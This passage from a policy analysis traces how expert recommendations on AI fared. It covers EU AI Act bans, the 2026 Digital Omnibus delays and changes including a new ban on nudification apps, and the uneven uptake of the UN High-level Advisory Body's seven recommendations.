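|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Critical concern | Ban |
| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Critical concern | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI that conceals what it is | Critical concern | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
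| Research on autonomous weapons | Critical concern | Not covered, because the Act excludes military AI |

The dilution inside the group did not last on every subject, since the group itself revived the ban on scoring and legislators turned it into law. It is harder to say how much credit the experts deserve, because Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, before becoming president of the European Commission, and the European Parliament had its own reasons to want bans. Metzinger suspected that companies and politicians were using ethics debates to delay or replace regulation, which he called "ethics washing". If anyone had that plan, it delayed regulation by a few years at most.

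The law also treated the four subjects very differently. Few European companies sold social scoring, so hardly anyone opposed a ban. Police forces wanted to use facial recognition and got exceptions. Member states guard their control over defence, and the law excludes military AI entirely.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. The European Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems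 and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, delays of 16 and 12 months.

#### The case for delay

The best argument for the delay is that the EU was not ready. The Act's requirements are general, and companies need technical standards to turn them into steps they can follow and inspectors can check. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the change to delays in the standards and in the national bodies that would supervise companies and check their products. Compliance had therefore become a heavier burden than legislators had expected. Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, makes the same case in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A company that spent heavily on compliance in August 2026 might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared.

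Competitiveness was the other motive. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), described the Omnibus as a step towards a more competitive Europe. The Council, which represents the member states, traced the wider campaign for simpler rules to reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi.

#### The case against

People who apply for jobs or loans will go without the Act's protection for another 16 months, although the EU decided in 2024 that they needed it. Some of the loss will be lasting, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A developer can therefore sell a CV-sorting system in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it does not significantly change the design.

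The delay also rewarded the national governments that had failed to set up their supervisors on time, because governments voted in the Council to postpone the rules that those supervisors would enforce. Nothing guarantees that everyone will be ready in December 2027. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline, but legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, there will be pressure for another extension.

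Opponents of heavy regulation were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus, whose changes were mostly cosmetic, only gave the EU more time. If Raposo is right, the same dispute will return as the new dates approach.

By the summer of 2026 a short delay was probably justified, because enforcing duties without standards or supervisors would have achieved little. This does little to excuse the two years in which European governments and standards bodies failed to prepare.

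#### Changes that will last

Besides changing dates, the Omnibus weakened the duty on organisations to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They now only have to take measures to support this knowledge. The original duty had applied since February 2025, which contradicts the conclusion in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, that nothing already in force was rolled back. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. They removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, leaving the European Commission to write rules for it under a separate law. The high-risk duties have been enacted, but they now start later and cover somewhat less.

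The Omnibus also delayed the sandboxes, giving national authorities until August 2027 to set them up, a year longer than before. Because the sandboxes are a promotion measure with industry support, their delay suggests that unprepared authorities were a large part of the problem and that legislators were not simply singling out safety.

The deadlines for other safety duties did not change. ComplexDiscovery notes that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises developers of general-purpose models, still gained its full enforcement role in August 2026. Britain and Australia have no equivalent in law.

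#### The ban on nudification apps

The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has been in force since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Users break the law only if they make such material on purpose. Developers may still build models that can produce it, as long as they do not put them on the market without safeguards.

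This ban took just over a year from the European Commission's proposal to its start date, although on a simple version of the instrument explanation a ban should be the hardest measure to pass. The same law postponed much milder duties. The Act's first eight bans also took effect early, six months after the Act came into force. But in California, a ban on releasing dangerous models helped to defeat an entire bill.

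The difference is probably in what the bans would have stopped. The Californian ban might have kept a leading developer from selling its main product. The makers of nudification apps are few and unpopular, their victims are easy to identify, and a large company can comply by filtering its output. The nudification ban can also take effect without technical standards, whereas an employer with a CV-sorting system has to work out how to measure bias and how much is too much. "Ban" is therefore too broad a category to predict much by itself, and a narrow ban can be easier to adopt than a broad testing requirement.

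### The United Nations advisory body

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI had a much weaker sponsor. Secretary-General António Guterres convened it in October 2023 for 12 months, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the UN. The Secretary-General cannot pass laws or levy taxes, so almost everything the body proposed needed governments to agree.

The UN report *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, made seven recommendations. Three days after its publication, the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that took up several of them.

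| Recommendation | Purpose and instrument | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Mixed, new body | In operation |
| Policy dialogue on AI governance | Mixed, regular meetings | In operation |
| AI standards exchange | Mixed, voluntary guidance | Undecided, with a call in the Compact for standards bodies to cooperate |
| Capacity development network | Promotion, new body | Undecided, with a general promise in the Compact of training partnerships |
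| Global fund for AI | Promotion, money | Undecided, with a request in the Compact for voluntary funding options |
| Global AI data framework | Mixed, voluntary guidance | Undecided, with a UN working group on data governance |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Mixed, new body | Diluted so far, as an office for digital technology in general |

Only two years have passed, which is too soon to call any of these dropped.

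#### Studying and convening

The scientific panel and the dialogue did best. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas it covers, including the economy, security and child safety. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The first dialogue, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society, opened in Geneva on 6 July (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). By November new co-chairs were preparing the second, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue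 on AI* (2026).

Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months before the final advice appeared, and their first draft, from April 2024, already contained both a panel and a dialogue. The advisory body's ideas had also been in circulation since its interim report in December 2023. As with Matt Clifford's plan in Britain, the quick reply suggests earlier contact between the advisers and the people they advised.

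Both bodies cost little and leave governments free to do as they like. The UN panel assesses evidence but has no mandate to prescribe policy or cover military AI. Even so, its survival isn't assured. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose their authority if they fail to balance scientific independence against political legitimacy.

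#### Spending money

The fund has had a harder start than the panel and the dialogue, which already have a formal mandate from the General Assembly. The fund would help countries use AI when they lack computing power, data and trained people, which makes it the clearest promotion measure of the seven. Member states asked the Secretary-General only for ways to finance this work through voluntary contributions.

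So far, the bodies that study and convene have done better than the fund meant to spend money. In national politics, spending tends to be the easier option. The UN has no taxpayers of its own, so it has to ask a few rich states for money, and each knows exactly how much it would be giving to others. In Wilson's terms, the costs are concentrated, much as they are when a safety rule falls on a few companies. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single fund, and donors may still contribute.

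The office was also easier to create than the fund, because the UN could build on staff it already had. In January 2025, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. AI is an important part of its work, but the advisory body had asked for an office devoted to AI.

#### Binding limits

None of the seven recommendations would put a binding limit on AI. The UN's *Governing AI for Humanity press release* describes the proposals as "light institutional mechanisms" that would complement existing efforts. Members may have expected states to refuse anything stronger. They may also have disagreed among themselves, since the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* explains that it represents a majority consensus and that no member had to endorse every point.

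The UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* discusses an international AI agency but does not propose creating one. The discussion comes after the recommendations, in a separate section of reflections under a heading that ends in a question mark. The members thought that states might have to consider a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

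The members postponed the decision until there was clearer evidence of danger. According to Xinhua, the scientific panel they recommended has since warned that conclusive evidence may come too late for governments to act on it.
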